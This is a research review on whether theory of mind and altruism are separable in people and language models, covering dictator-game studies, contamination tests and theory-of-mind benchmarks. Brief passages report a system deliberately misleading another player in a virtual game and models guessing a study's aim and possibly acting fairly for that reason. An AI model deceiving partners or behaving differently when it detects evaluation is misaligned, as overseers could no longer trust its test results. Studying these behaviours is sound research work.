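A training experiment can try to change caring and understanding one at a time. In *Distinct mental trainings differentially affect altruistically motivated, norm motivated, and self-reported prosocial behaviour* (2018), Böckler, Tusche and colleagues followed 332 adults aged 20 to 55, most of whom took up to nine months of mental training in three-month modules. They practised compassion, gratitude and care in the Affect module, taking others' perspectives and observing their own thoughts in the Perspective module, and attention to the present moment in the Presence module. Ninety people took the measurements without any training.

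The researchers combined several measures of altruism into one score, including gifts in a dictator game, real donations to charity and a computer maze in which players could spend their own keys to clear another player's path. After the Affect module, this score rose by 0.30 standard deviations relative to the untrained group. If the changes follow a bell curve, the average person who took the module improved more than about 62% of untrained people did. The Perspective and Presence modules had no significant effect.

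This supports the separation view, with some reservations. The main tests compared each module with no change and with the untrained group, so one module can reach significance while another misses it even if the true difference between them is small. The tests also measured altruism, not theory of mind, so they cannot show how much the Perspective module improved people's understanding of others. *Differential benefits of mental training types*, a paper on the same project, explains that limited money and time ruled out a group that took perspective training alone, so everyone who took the Perspective module had already spent at least three months on another one.

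All three modules made people describe themselves as more prosocial on questionnaires. But the changes in these descriptions were unrelated to changes in altruistic behaviour (a correlation of −0.02).

A smaller experiment, *The Role of Compassion in Altruistic Helping and Punishment Behavior*, compared two weeks of compassion training with training in reappraisal, which means reinterpreting upsetting events to make them less upsetting. Participants then saw a dictator treat a recipient unfairly and could spend their own money to help the recipient. Those who had practised compassion spent $1.14 on average, and those who had practised reappraisal spent $0.61. Only 30 people took part in this game, and reappraisal is not perspective-taking, so the result supports only the half of the argument that says changing how people respond to suffering can change what they give.

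Some experiments suggest that understanding others can make people care about them. Artinger and colleagues cite one in which researchers asked dictators to imagine themselves in the recipient's position, and the dictators offered more than a control group without that instruction. In another, participants cooperated more often with someone the researchers had portrayed as needy, even when they knew that this person would not cooperate in return. A defender of the separation view can answer that neither experiment changed anyone's ability to read minds. The instruction and the portrayal directed attention to someone's situation, and people who already cared somewhat then acted on it. By this reasoning, the same instruction should have no effect on a player who doesn't care at all, and a language model might be such a player.

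### Models that reason before they answer

If understanding and caring are separate in language models, a model could become more capable without becoming more generous. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared four models with counterparts that write out a chain of reasoning before answering. All the models date from 2024 and early 2025, and each played each game 100 times.

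In the dictator game, the model had 100 points and its partner had none. In the other two games, players had to give everything or keep everything. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players with 100 points each decided at the same time whether to give their points to the other, who would receive double. Each player did better by keeping, whatever the other did, but both did better if both gave than if both kept. In the public goods game, four players could give to a shared pot, which was then doubled.

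| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Average share given as dictator | Gave in prisoner's dilemma | Paid into public goods pot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 49.6% → 42.0% | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47.3% → 29.7% | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 48.8% → 27.6% | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 41.0% → 32.1% | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

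The reasoning version gave less in every comparison, but the size of the drop varied widely, and DeepSeek-V3 hardly cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma to begin with. Li and Shirado took their title from a 2012 study by Rand, Greene and Nowak, who found that people who decided faster were more likely to cooperate in a public goods game. Researchers still dispute what that finding means.

Even DeepSeek-R1, the least generous of these models in the dictator game, gave almost exactly the human average of 28%, so "greed" is a strong word for these results. The models without reasoning were unusual because they gave far more than people do.

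The average for o1 is also a poor guide to how it played, because the model gave nothing in 16 of its 100 games. If it gave exactly half in the other 84, its average would be 42.0% with a standard deviation of 18.3 percentage points, which are the figures Li and Shirado report. So o1 appears to have still split the points evenly in most games and occasionally kept everything. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude with extended thinking instead gave a smaller share fairly consistently.

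These results would directly support the separation view only if the reasoning models understood the other player at least as well as their counterparts do. Li and Shirado found that longer reasoning was associated with less giving, but they did not measure theory of mind, so it is unclear whether understanding played any part. The paired models may also differ in other ways. OpenAI released o1 seven months after GPT-4o, and Li and Shirado assume that the two share their foundations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet allows a cleaner comparison because the researchers only switched its extended thinking on or off. With thinking on, its cooperation fell by just 4 to 6 percentage points, though its dictator gifts fell by about 9.

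A reasoning model may treat the game as a maximisation exercise. The prompt describes points and rules but contains nothing about the partner's life, so it looks much like a problem with a correct numerical answer. Li and Shirado similarly speculate that reasoning techniques grew out of work on beating experts at poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. If so, o1 might behave quite differently towards a named person in need, and its understanding of other people would have little effect on how it plays the game.

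Some of the results don't fit pure maximisation, however. o1 still gave points away most of the time as a dictator. As a responder in the ultimatum game, DeepSeek-R1 set an average minimum of 22 points, compared with 10 for DeepSeek-V3, although a pure maximiser would accept any positive offer. Claude also set a higher minimum with extended thinking than without it. In contrast, o1 set a lower minimum than GPT-4o and was less likely to give up a few points to punish a player who had taken points from someone else (59% against 98%). Reasoning reduced giving in all four families but had no consistent effect on the willingness to punish unfairness.

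In repeated games, o1's reasoning did not serve it well either. Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 into groups of four that played the public goods game for ten rounds, without telling them how long it would last. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by keeping its points while the others contributed. But GPT-4o then contributed less often, and groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall. Groups of only GPT-4o finished with 3,932 points on average, against 740 for groups of only o1. A selfish player who foresaw how the others would react might have contributed to keep them contributing, so it would be a mistake to conclude that o1 understood the other players well but did not care about them.

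Results for these models don't carry over easily to other settings. DeepSeek-R1 gave 27.6% here but almost nothing under the different instructions Polachek and colleagues used.

Li and Shirado also varied the amount of reasoning within a single model, which avoids comparing two different models. They had GPT-4o play single-round public goods games while writing out a set number of reasoning steps. With no chain of thought, it contributed 96% of the time. With five or six steps, cooperation fell by about 60%, and with 15 steps it was 33%. Asking the model to reflect on its first answer and respond again cut cooperation by 57.7%.

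GPT-4o wrote these steps itself. In one trial with five steps, it clarified the objective, worked through the consequences of contributing its points and of keeping them, and compared the outcomes. The last step was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest. The prompt contained no instruction to pursue self-interest, so the model must have picked up that aim in training, perhaps from the many texts that explain such games in those terms.

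## The case that models repeat what people have written about these games

In the reasoning that Polachek and colleagues reprint, DeepSeek-R1 used past experiments as well as the rules to consider how an ultimatum-game responder might feel. It mentioned studies in which people rejected low offers, and wrote that proposers in many experiments offer around 30–40%. Economists have been publishing ultimatum-game experiments since 1982, and Engel's meta-analysis of the dictator game covered 616 experiments. Textbooks and lecture notes repeat the instructions and the results. A model trained on this material might produce an allocation much as it names the capital of France, without considering the recipient.

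Researchers call it contamination when the training data contain a test, its answers or its published results. Contamination can inflate a model's score on a theory-of-mind test. In the dictator game, which has no correct answer, an allocation of $5 may instead reflect the literature and reveal little about how the model would divide things in a situation that nobody has written about.

A model can recall published results and still make a decision, though. DeepSeek-R1 recalled a figure of 30–40%, or 6 to 8 of its 20 rupees, but offered 5. It seems to have used the studies as information about responders, as a person who had taken an economics course might. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) points out that published research affects people too, and cites a study in which economics students were more likely to reach the outcomes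 that game theory predicts.

### Three ways to learn an even split

Texts about the dictator game describe several ways to divide the money. A self-interested player gives nothing, people in experiments give 28% on average, and a common idea of fairness is to give half. The claim that a model repeats its training data therefore fits almost any allocation, including DeepSeek-R1's habit of giving nothing, unless someone specifies what the model has learned. An even split could come from three sources.

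The model may have learned how people actually divide the money. If so, over 100 games it would keep all $10 about 36 times, split the money evenly in only some games, and give away $2.83 on average. If it always chose the most common human answer instead of varying its choices as people do, it would keep the $10 every time.

A model may instead have learned the norm that an even split is fair, which appears in stories about children sharing a cake as well as in economics. It would then give close to half in nearly every game, including games played with rice or an odd sum of money, because the norm applies whether or not anyone has run that experiment.

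The model may instead have learned to give the polite answer when it was trained to be a helpful assistant, which companies usually do after a model has learned from text. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and training makes answers like the ones they prefer more likely. If they prefer generous answers, the model may give half or even more, and an earlier version without this training should give less. The training could also strengthen a norm the model had already learned from text, so these last two explanations can both be true.

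### What GPT-4 expects people to give

A model that has learned the human results should be able to state them. Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2025), in *A publicly available benchmark for assessing large language models' ability to predict*, collected 106 sets of dictator-game instructions, and the resulting choices, from experiments with people in 12 countries. They asked four chatbots (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing) to predict those choices.

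GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but not Bard and Bing, reproduced three types of human behaviour: self-interested people keep all the money, inequity-averse people split it evenly, and fully altruistic people give it all away. But both models predicted too few self-interested people and too many altruists, which Capraro and colleagues call an "optimistic bias".

Their earlier draft, *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest* (2023), reports GPT-4's results on a slightly larger set of 108 instructions. In each prompt, the researchers gave GPT-4 the instructions from one experiment and asked it to imagine 1,000 people in the country concerned and estimate how many would make each choice. In the 94 standard dictator games, people gave 30.6% on average, close to Engel's figure. GPT-4 predicted 42.4%, and it overestimated giving in 74 of the 94 games.

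For 41 of these experiments, the researchers could compare the whole distribution of choices:

| Choice | People who made it | GPT-4's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Gave nothing | 34.7% | 22.3% |
| Gave half | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| Gave everything | 8.5% | 21.6% |

GPT-4 placed the three peaks correctly but predicted that total generosity would be two and a half times as common as it is. According to the draft, GPT-4 also predicted too few even splits. The published abstract omits that claim, so the middle row deserves more caution than the other two.

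GPT-4 was similarly right about directions and wrong about amounts in eight games that also let the dictator take money from the recipient. It correctly predicted that fewer people would give anything. However, it predicted that people would give money on average, when they took more than they gave.

Six further experiments allowed only two choices, all or nothing, and differed only in the verb used to describe the choices. Only 5% of people chose the altruistic option when the verb was "boost", compared with 29% when it was "steal" and the altruistic option was not to steal. GPT-4 correctly predicted the most altruism for "steal", but it overestimated both rates, predicting 55% for "steal" and 36.8% for "boost".

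In their draft, Capraro and colleagues checked for contamination. They report that GPT-4's training data ended in 2021, so it couldn't have read later studies. If it was recalling the results of particular experiments, it should have predicted older and more famous ones more accurately. Its accuracy had no statistically significant relationship with year of publication or number of citations. An analysis of about a hundred experiments could miss a modest effect, but GPT-4 seems to have had a general and rather flattering idea of how people play, and no precise memory of each study's results.

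### Why half is hard to explain as recall of results

The models' own allocations resemble the human results even less. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) had eight models play the dictator game with ten neutrally worded versions of the instructions, up to ten times each. Most models centred on an even split. When they departed from it, they tended to give more, and Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away most of the money. Only Qwen leaned more often towards keeping it.

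GPT-4o gave away an average of 49.6% of its points in Li and Shirado's experiment, which also rules out the possibility that it was imitating the spread of human choices. A model doing that would have given nothing in 36 of its 100 games, so it would have had to give away more than three quarters of its points in the other 64 to reach the same average.

Two reasoning models in that experiment, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, did come close to the human average. DeepSeek-R1 gave a similar share fairly consistently, whereas people mostly give nothing or half, so it didn't reproduce the spread of human choices either. It might have memorized the average and given that amount. But it gave almost nothing under Polachek and colleagues' instructions, so if it has memorized the average, it doesn't reliably give it.

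Models playing the dictator game might also be recalling results from the ultimatum game, where half is the most common human offer. A model that confuses the two games should offer about half in the ultimatum game as well. In a study by Polachek and colleagues, GPT-4 offered less than half as much in the ultimatum game as it gave in the dictator game, although the instructions for the two games differed in more than the recipient's right to refuse.

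Simple recall of the published dictator-game results is a poor explanation for most models' even splits. A learned norm explains them much better, but the model would still have picked up the answer from text without considering the particular recipient.

### Asking a model whether it knows the game

The most direct test for contamination is a recall probe, in which the researcher asks the model what it knows about the game. Barrie and Törnberg ran one in response to an experiment by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, in which models repeatedly paired up and each chose one of several options. Both players gained 100 points if they chose the same option and lost 50 if they didn't. The groups settled on a shared choice, and Ashery and colleagues called this the spontaneous emergence of a social convention. Barrie and Törnberg objected that the models may already have known from the literature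 how such games end.

Researchers showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the setup resembled a known theory, what a player should do after a success and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game, in which players do best by making the same choice, and said that a player should repeat a successful choice. They were worse at predicting that everyone would converge on one option, though many did.

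This shows that the models could recognise the type of game when asked, but not that they used this knowledge when they played. A model can also work out from the payoffs that it should repeat a successful choice, without having read about coordination games. Barrie and Törnberg claim only that the two explanations would produce the same behaviour.

A probe for the dictator game could be stricter, because nobody can derive an average of 28% from the rules. A researcher could ask a model for the average result of a particular experiment, or give it the first half of the published instructions and check whether it completes them word for word. Barrie and Törnberg mention a related method that measures how predictable a text is to a model. If the original instructions are much more predictable than a fresh paraphrase of equal difficulty, they were probably in the model's training data.

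Newer models often recognise what researchers are studying. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), a paper on the validity of simulated societies of language models, gave six models the instructions from 576 studies and asked them to infer each study's aim. The models, which included GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, were right in 65.2% of cases. On the 16 bargaining studies, a category that includes the ultimatum and dictator games, five models were right more than half the time and the sixth was never right. A model that guesses a study is about fairness may act fairly for that reason, even if it remembers no results.

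In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues accept that contamination may be a real problem for the ultimatum game, where the human results are well established. In informal trials in early 2024, most of the models they questioned said that they had based their ultimatum-game choices on the existing literature. Ashery and colleagues argue that their own coordination game is different, because models could not have learned from any literature which of several equivalent options to settle on.

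Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, reached the opposite conclusion about six models in the ultimatum game. They read the reasons the models gave for their offers and judged that "Parrot Mode", their name for copying responses from published experiments, plays "little to no role".

Neither finding is strong, because a model asked directly about its sources may agree with whatever the question suggests, and a model's explanation of an offer need not mention where the idea came from. Araujo and Uhlig warn that the stated reasons don't reliably show what produced an offer. Some models even described the game as zero-sum, although a rejection leaves both players with nothing.

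### Changing the game

Researchers can also change the game and see whether the model still gives the familiar answer, much as others have altered the details of theory-of-mind stories. The simplest change is to rename the game and its players. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that such disguises will work, because a model can still recognise the game's structure. They suggest inventing a completely new game, but researchers would then need to know how people play it before they could judge whether models play like people.

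Another option is to change what the players divide. Einwiller and colleagues tried eight amounts, some with as many as 20 decimal places, and replaced dollars with other currencies, litres of water and kilograms of rice. Most models still centred on an even split, and the DeepSeek and Claude models hardly moved from it. It is very unlikely that every model's training data included an experiment with each of these amounts and goods, so the models were probably applying a general rule, as they would if they had learned a norm. Gemini was more erratic and tended to give a larger share of larger sums, whereas people tend to give a smaller share.

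Half is an obvious answer for litres of water too, so a harder test would change the payoffs so that giving half the tokens no longer splits the money equally. Suppose the dictator has ten tokens, each worth $1 to her and $3 to the recipient. If she gives five, she keeps $5 and the recipient gets $15. She has to give 2.5 tokens to leave both with $7.50, and all ten to make the total as large as possible. A model that has only learned to say "half" would give five tokens, while one that has learned to equalise what people receive would give 2.5.

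Polachek and colleagues' ultimatum game is a similar check on recall, because they reused Andersen's published instructions almost unchanged. A model repeating that study's results would match the human offers at the smallest sum and offer half that share at the largest. No model did this. GPT-4 and Opus 4.1 came close to the human average across all the stakes, but their offers did not decline steadily. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro's offers did, and they started far too low.

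*Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (Dong, Kunievsky and Evans, 2026) reports the broadest test of unfamiliar stories. The researchers wrote 40 versions of each of seven economic tasks, with different stories but the same choices and payoffs, and gave them to several models. They used some of the stories to fit a simple rule that predicted a model's choices from the payoffs, and applied it to a story they had held back. They compared its predictions with those of a rule fitted to the held-back story. Their score runs from 0, when the two rules perform identically, to 1.

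The dictator game scored 0.525 on average, level with a game about trust and worse than the other five tasks. A choice between lotteries scored 0.052. If the models had recognised a dictator game behind every story and recalled one fixed answer, the dictator game should also have scored close to 0. They may have recognised it in only some stories, or the stories may have called up different norms, since fairness between friends may differ from fairness between a manager and an employee.

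Dong and colleagues did not set out to test for contamination and did not ask the models whether they recognised the games. Their score of 0.525 is also a worst-case measure, so it doesn't mean the stories changed the gifts by half.

Asking the models to reason step by step cut the average score by about 80% in two-player games with an explicit table of payoffs, but raised it by 2% in the dictator game and 21% in the ultimatum game. Reasoning may help a model give the same answer across different stories when game theory offers a clear solution, whether the model remembers that solution or works it out. Game theory offers no such solution when the choice depends on what seems fair.

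### Comparing models before and after later training

None of these tests can easily show whether a model is repeating a norm it learned from text or giving a polite answer it learned during fine-tuning. To separate the two, researchers can compare a base model, which has only learned to continue text, with its fine-tuned version. A base model may not follow instructions, so researchers would give it an unfinished account of a dictator game that ends just before the amount, and record how likely it is to continue with each number from 0 to 10.

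If the base model already favours $5, the norm probably came from the pretraining text. If its answers spread out as people's do, with many zeros, and the fine-tuned version nearly always gives $5 or more, the norm more likely came from fine-tuning. The researcher would have to give both versions the same unfinished account to complete, because a chat prompt might itself change the answers.

Capraro and colleagues, Einwiller and colleagues, and Araujo and Uhlig all suggest that later training may have made models more generous or more optimistic about people. None compared a base model with its fine-tuned version, so this is still a hypothesis.

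The best indirect evidence that models give the polite answer is that some give away more than half, which we wouldn't expect from the human averages or the even-split norm. In Araujo and Uhlig's ultimatum games, Llama 3.2 offered 68% on average and Mistral 62%. But the models often justified large offers as a way to avoid rejection. Mistral advised one proposer to keep $1 and offer $9 to make acceptance more likely, which is poor strategy but not obviously politeness. Recipients can't reject offers in the dictator game, so the models that gave away most of the money in Einwiller and colleagues' experiment are better evidence.

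If later training rewards generosity, it doesn't do so uniformly. GPT-5 mini offered only 7.5% on average, and often explained that a rational responder should accept any positive amount. The larger Llama model's average of 44% is close to the human average, but it combines very different offers. With $10 to divide, the model offered about 92% when it played for itself against another AI and about 20% when it advised a human proposer.

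## Whether passing a theory-of-mind test shows an ability the model uses when it acts

Psychologists have been publishing stories like the Sally-Anne test since the 1980s, so a model's training data may include the answers, just as it may include statements that an even split is fair. Researchers can reduce this problem by writing new stories. But even a model that correctly answers questions about a new story may not use that ability when it makes its own decisions.

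### The dispute over the stories

Kosinski tested 11 models on 40 new false-belief tasks. A research assistant who did not know the study's hypothesis wrote them, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). Each task had eight scenarios: a false-belief story, three close variants in which the character's belief was true, and reversed versions of all four, in which a bag of chocolate might carry a popcorn label. A model had to get all eight right to solve the task. A model that guessed between two answers in each scenario would solve at most about one task in 256.

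GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks in June 2023, about as many as six-year-old children do. A task counted as solved only if the model got all eight of its scenarios right, so if GPT-4's errors fell at random, it got about 96.5% of the individual scenarios right (0.965⁸ ≈ 0.75).

The strict scoring lowered weaker models' scores more than stronger models' scores. In an earlier version of the study, a GPT-3.5 model was right 93% of the time, which *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes as comparable to a nine-year-old. Under the eight-scenario rule, the same model solved 20% of the tasks.

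Ullman had already challenged the earlier version in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. He took the story in which Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and made the bag transparent. Sam can now see the popcorn, so the label shouldn't fool her. When given a sentence to complete about what she believes is in the bag, GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95% and "popcorn" 0%.

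When the unfinished sentence was about what Sam loves eating, the same model favoured "popcorn" by 58% to 36%. In an earlier draft, Ullman had reported "chocolate" here as well, apparently because he had typed two spaces instead of one in the middle of the story, which doesn't change what Sam can see.

GPT-3.5 also predicted that Sam would believe the label when the story said that she couldn't read, and even when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. In another story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is out. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that Mark would think the cat was in the basket, even though he had moved it. The model may have learned that people in such stories look in the wrong place, without tracking what each person knows.

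Ullman argues that one such failure can outweigh many successes. His analogy is a machine that answers 100 simple multiplications correctly and then fails on 213 × 261. The machine scores above 99%, but it has probably memorised answers rather than learned to multiply.

Kosinski, as quoted in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), objected that Ullman had selected only two of the 40 tasks and tested an older model. Strachan and colleagues raise a more serious objection. They gave altered stories of this kind to 757 people as well as to GPT models. The models did badly, but people, who presumably have theory of mind, also failed on half of the alterations. They may have followed the familiar script or not considered that a person can see through transparent plastic, and a model could fail for the same reasons.

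These results are now out of date, and a current model's success on the same items would be hard to interpret because the items have been public since 2023. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) call this problem "training away", in which companies keep updating their models with new test items, so scores rise even if the underlying computations stay the same.

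A low score can also be misleading. In the tests by Strachan and colleagues, GPT-4's only weak result was on faux pas. In one story, Lisa insults Jill's new curtains. GPT-4 recognised that Jill would feel hurt, but when asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, it tended to answer that the story did not say.

The researchers considered three explanations: GPT-4 might be unable to infer what Lisa knew, it might identify the possibilities but be unable to rank them, or it might identify the more likely one but be too cautious to commit to it. When they asked instead whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or that she didn't, GPT-4 answered every item correctly, which supports the third explanation.

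Llama 2 beat the human participants on the original question, where the correct answer is always that the speaker did not know. But the follow-up suggested that it tended to attribute ignorance to people whether or not the story supported this. So the original test underestimated GPT-4 and overestimated Llama 2.

Hu and colleagues think that much of the dispute arises because "having" theory of mind can mean giving the same answers as people, or also reaching them by the same kind of computation. They illustrate the difference with the mirror test, in which an animal with a dot on its forehead shows that it recognises its reflection by touching the dot. A robot programmed to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot would pass without recognising itself. Most of the evidence that models have theory of mind concerns their answers, while most of the evidence against it concerns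 how they reach those answers, so both sides may be right.

Whether a model's computation resembles a person's matters less for generosity. A model could work out what the recipient wants in a way unlike any person and still take it into account, while a model that reasons exactly as people do when asked about a story could fail to use that reasoning when it divides $10.

### Predicting a move and acting on the prediction

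Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) address that last possibility in *Position*, which argues that most theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models are "broken". They distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict other people's behaviour, beliefs, desires and emotions, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to a particular partner. Psychologists studying people often need to test only literal theory of mind, because someone who can predict a partner's next move will normally use the prediction. Riemer and colleagues argue that researchers cannot assume this of a language model.

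In one experiment, models played 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win earned 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If the opponent always played rock, a model that always played paper would earn 100 points, while one that chose evenly among the three moves would earn about 0.

With a separate prompt, the researchers asked each model to predict the opponent's next move. The percentage of correct predictions measures literal theory of mind. The measure of functional theory of mind is regret, which adds up over all rounds the difference

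*r\** − *r*

where *r* is what the player earned in a round and *r\** is what the best strategy would have earned. They also calculated the regret of an imaginary player that always made the best reply to the model's own predictions. The table converts their averages into points over 100 rounds.

| Player | Correct predictions | Points from acting on its predictions | Points it earned |
|---|---|---|---|
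| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 95 | 3 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 88 | 14 |
| Falcon 40B | 96.2% | 94 | 3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 95 | 46 |
| Simple program that learns from past moves | 97.4% | 96 | 92 |

Ranking the models by how well they predicted would show almost nothing about how well they played. Llama 2 70B predicted almost every round correctly but played hardly better than chance. Mixtral predicted no better but earned far more. In all three sizes of Llama 2, the chat version predicted slightly worse than the base version and earned slightly more, although the differences in earnings are uncertain.

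The models are old and fairly small by current standards. Choosing evenly among the moves is also the textbook solution to rock, paper, scissors, because no opponent can exploit it, so the models may have been repeating what they had read about the game, as they may also do in economic games. And since the models were asked for predictions in a separate prompt, a model may not have made any prediction before choosing its move. That possibility doesn't support using story tests to predict generosity, because a model playing a dictator game isn't asked what the recipient believes or feels either.

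Other work has found a similar gap. Hu and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 could track what characters believed but had trouble choosing actions to match. In *Doing Things with Words* (2025), GPT-4o-mini often failed to select fitting actions in simulated everyday situations, and it did about as badly with simple beliefs as with beliefs about beliefs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, calls this inconsistency the "knowing-doing gap".

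### Helping, coordinating and guiding

Three studies from 2026 looked for the gap in richer settings. The first, from May, is the closest to an experiment on theory of mind itself. In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026), Gong, Chen and colleagues took GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B and tried to improve their theory of mind in four ways:

- a prompt to foresee what the user might need next and reflect on it before answering;
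- a prompt to consider the user's knowledge, goals and possible misunderstandings;
- further training on theory-of-mind stories with correct answers;
- reinforcement learning on theory-of-mind problems, which they could apply only to Llama.

They then measured how well the modified models helped simulated users with mathematics, physics, moral questions, programming and editing. None of the methods produced a statistically significant improvement. On the questions about school subjects and morality, the best result was GPT-4o's rise from 83.18% to 83.43%. Llama's physics score fell by a statistically significant 6.55 points after training on the stories.

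Results were better for emotional support, where both prompts raised GPT-4o's overall score on 300 conversations about mental health from 7.37 to 7.58 (about 3%), with larger gains for listening and empathy. This result gives the most support to the idea that theory of mind makes a model more compassionate. However, the foresight prompt also told the model to keep a "helpful, engaging, and supportive tone", which could raise an empathy score without any better understanding of the user.

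The researchers also had 100 people talk to the models about problems such as a job crisis or academic pressure. In each of three rounds, the participants ranked replies from the modified and unmodified versions without knowing which was which. They showed no significant preference in either model family. GPT-4o's replies had an average rank of 2.43 with the perspective-taking prompt and 2.53 without modification, where 1 is best and 4 is worst.

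GPT-4o's theory of mind improved very little. Its score on one set of stories rose from 49% to between 51% and 52%, and on another set the perspective-taking prompt lowered it slightly. Small effects on conversations are unsurprising after such a weak intervention, so they are weak evidence that better theory of mind doesn't help.

Llama after reinforcement learning is the more informative case because its score on the second set of stories rose from 61% to 81%. But it did no better than the original Llama on the school and moral questions (70.8% against 71.4%). Its overall score did not change significantly in one set of emotional-support conversations and fell in the other, and its ethics scores fell significantly in both. Participants ranked its replies first 11% of the time, compared with 19% for the original. The large gain on story tests brought no visible benefit, although this is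 a single small model and the training may have damaged other abilities.

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, July 2026) measured theory of mind with a game rather than questions about a story. Two copies of the same model are each given a profession and have to choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. For a tailor and a surgeon, the words are "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches".

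The best choice depends on who knows what:

| What the players know | Expected word | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's profession | stitches | It connects both professions |
| The tailor knows the other is a surgeon, but the surgeon doesn't know who the tailor is | scalpel | The surgeon has no reason to think of sewing clothes, and the tailor can adapt |
| Neither knows the other's profession | bicycle | It doesn't depend on either profession |

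The players win or lose together, and the prompts tell each player what the other knows. A Schelling point is an option that people choose without communicating because each expects the other to choose it. To find one, a player has to use an inference about what the partner knows.

The researchers tested 14 models in ten scenarios, under all three conditions and with three prompts, for a total of 90 games per model and 1,260 overall. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only frontier model in the group, found the expected word almost every time in the first two conditions. The others did much worse. Even when both players knew everything, most models missed the expected word in more than half of the games. When only one player knew the other's profession, success rates were around 20–30%, which is far from reliable but well above the 6% that two players would achieve by choosing at random.

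When neither player knew the other's profession, most models failed nearly every time unless the prompt told them to think about what the other player knew and would do. With that instruction, most succeeded in 10–30% of games. Gemini 3.1 Pro also struggled without that instruction. Models usually failed by choosing a word related to their own profession, as if their partner could know it.

Rocca and colleagues read these mistakes mainly as failures to keep track of what the other player knows, which is a failure of literal theory of mind. Much of the problem therefore arose before the models had a correct inference to act on. But they also found many games in which the written reasoning correctly described what both players knew and the players still chose different words. They treat this as a failure to turn a correct inference into a good choice. Some of these cases may have a simpler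 cause, because a player that reasons perfectly still loses if its partner makes a mistake.

The study is a pilot with no human comparison group. People might not agree that "bicycle" is the obvious choice for two strangers, so the low scores in that condition are the hardest to interpret. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led the other models, also wrote the scenarios and judged the models' reasoning. Its lead may be somewhat exaggerated, because a model that chose the words may more easily predict which word its own copy will pick as the natural link between a tailor and a surgeon.

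The third study, *Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, August 2026), tested 11 vision-language models, which process images as well as text. The models were given bodies in a virtual room. One player knows which of two boxes contains a reward. The other has to infer which one from the first player's movements, gaze, facial expressions and answers to questions. After ten rounds, the box closest to the second player opens.

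The first player was supposed to help the second in half of the games and mislead it in the other half. The researchers also varied whether the first player should model the second player's beliefs. A competitor that models those beliefs should lead the second player to the empty box, while one that doesn't will head for the reward and give its location away. Each model played 200 games, 50 in each of the four combinations.

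Telling the models to consider the other player's beliefs had no reliable effect in the expected direction. Most could not produce a clear signal with their movements and gaze. One that could, InternVL 14B, moved and looked towards the reward fairly consistently when it was supposed to help, but the second player, another copy of the model, barely responded. Several models favored one of the boxes and succeeded when the reward was there.

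A hybrid system called PCM-LLM, which has a separate component for reasoning about beliefs and choosing actions from them, succeeded in all four combinations. Scores range from 1, when the second player always follows the first player's signals, to −1, when it always does the opposite. As a competitor, PCM-LLM scored 0.90 when it ignored beliefs and −0.44 when it modelled them. Yan and colleagues interpret the negative score as successful deception. The game can therefore be played successfully, but a system designed for this kind of reasoning has an obvious advantage over a general model.

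The study's design does not fully support its title. Yan and colleagues did not ask the models separate questions about what the other player believed, so a model that failed may not have had a correct belief to act on. They tested only open models with at most 15 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and no people played the game. Seeing and moving in a virtual room also caused difficulties that have little to do with theory of mind. For example, an InternVL model with 8 billion parameters gave clearer signals in the helping games when the researchers took its images away.

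### From cooperating to giving

In the word game and in rock, paper, scissors, a model that used a correct inference about the other player would have scored more points. In the support conversations, understanding the user was part of doing the job well. The dictator game has no such incentive. If high scores on story tests often fail to carry over to tasks that reward using the ability, there is less reason to expect them to carry over to giving in the dictator game.

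Models' scores on story tests may only weakly predict how much they give, even if the scores predict how well they use theory of mind in games. Suppose that test scores have a correlation of 0.5 with this skill, and that the skill has a correlation of 0.2 with giving. If test scores and giving have no other connection, their correlation is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so test scores would account for 1% of the variation in giving.

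A model that fails to work out what a surgeon knows about a tailor might still use the much easier inference that a recipient would like more money. Someone who thinks that understanding leads to generosity could raise this as an objection, but if the dictator game requires only the easy inference, a higher score on a difficult test adds nothing the model needs to be generous.

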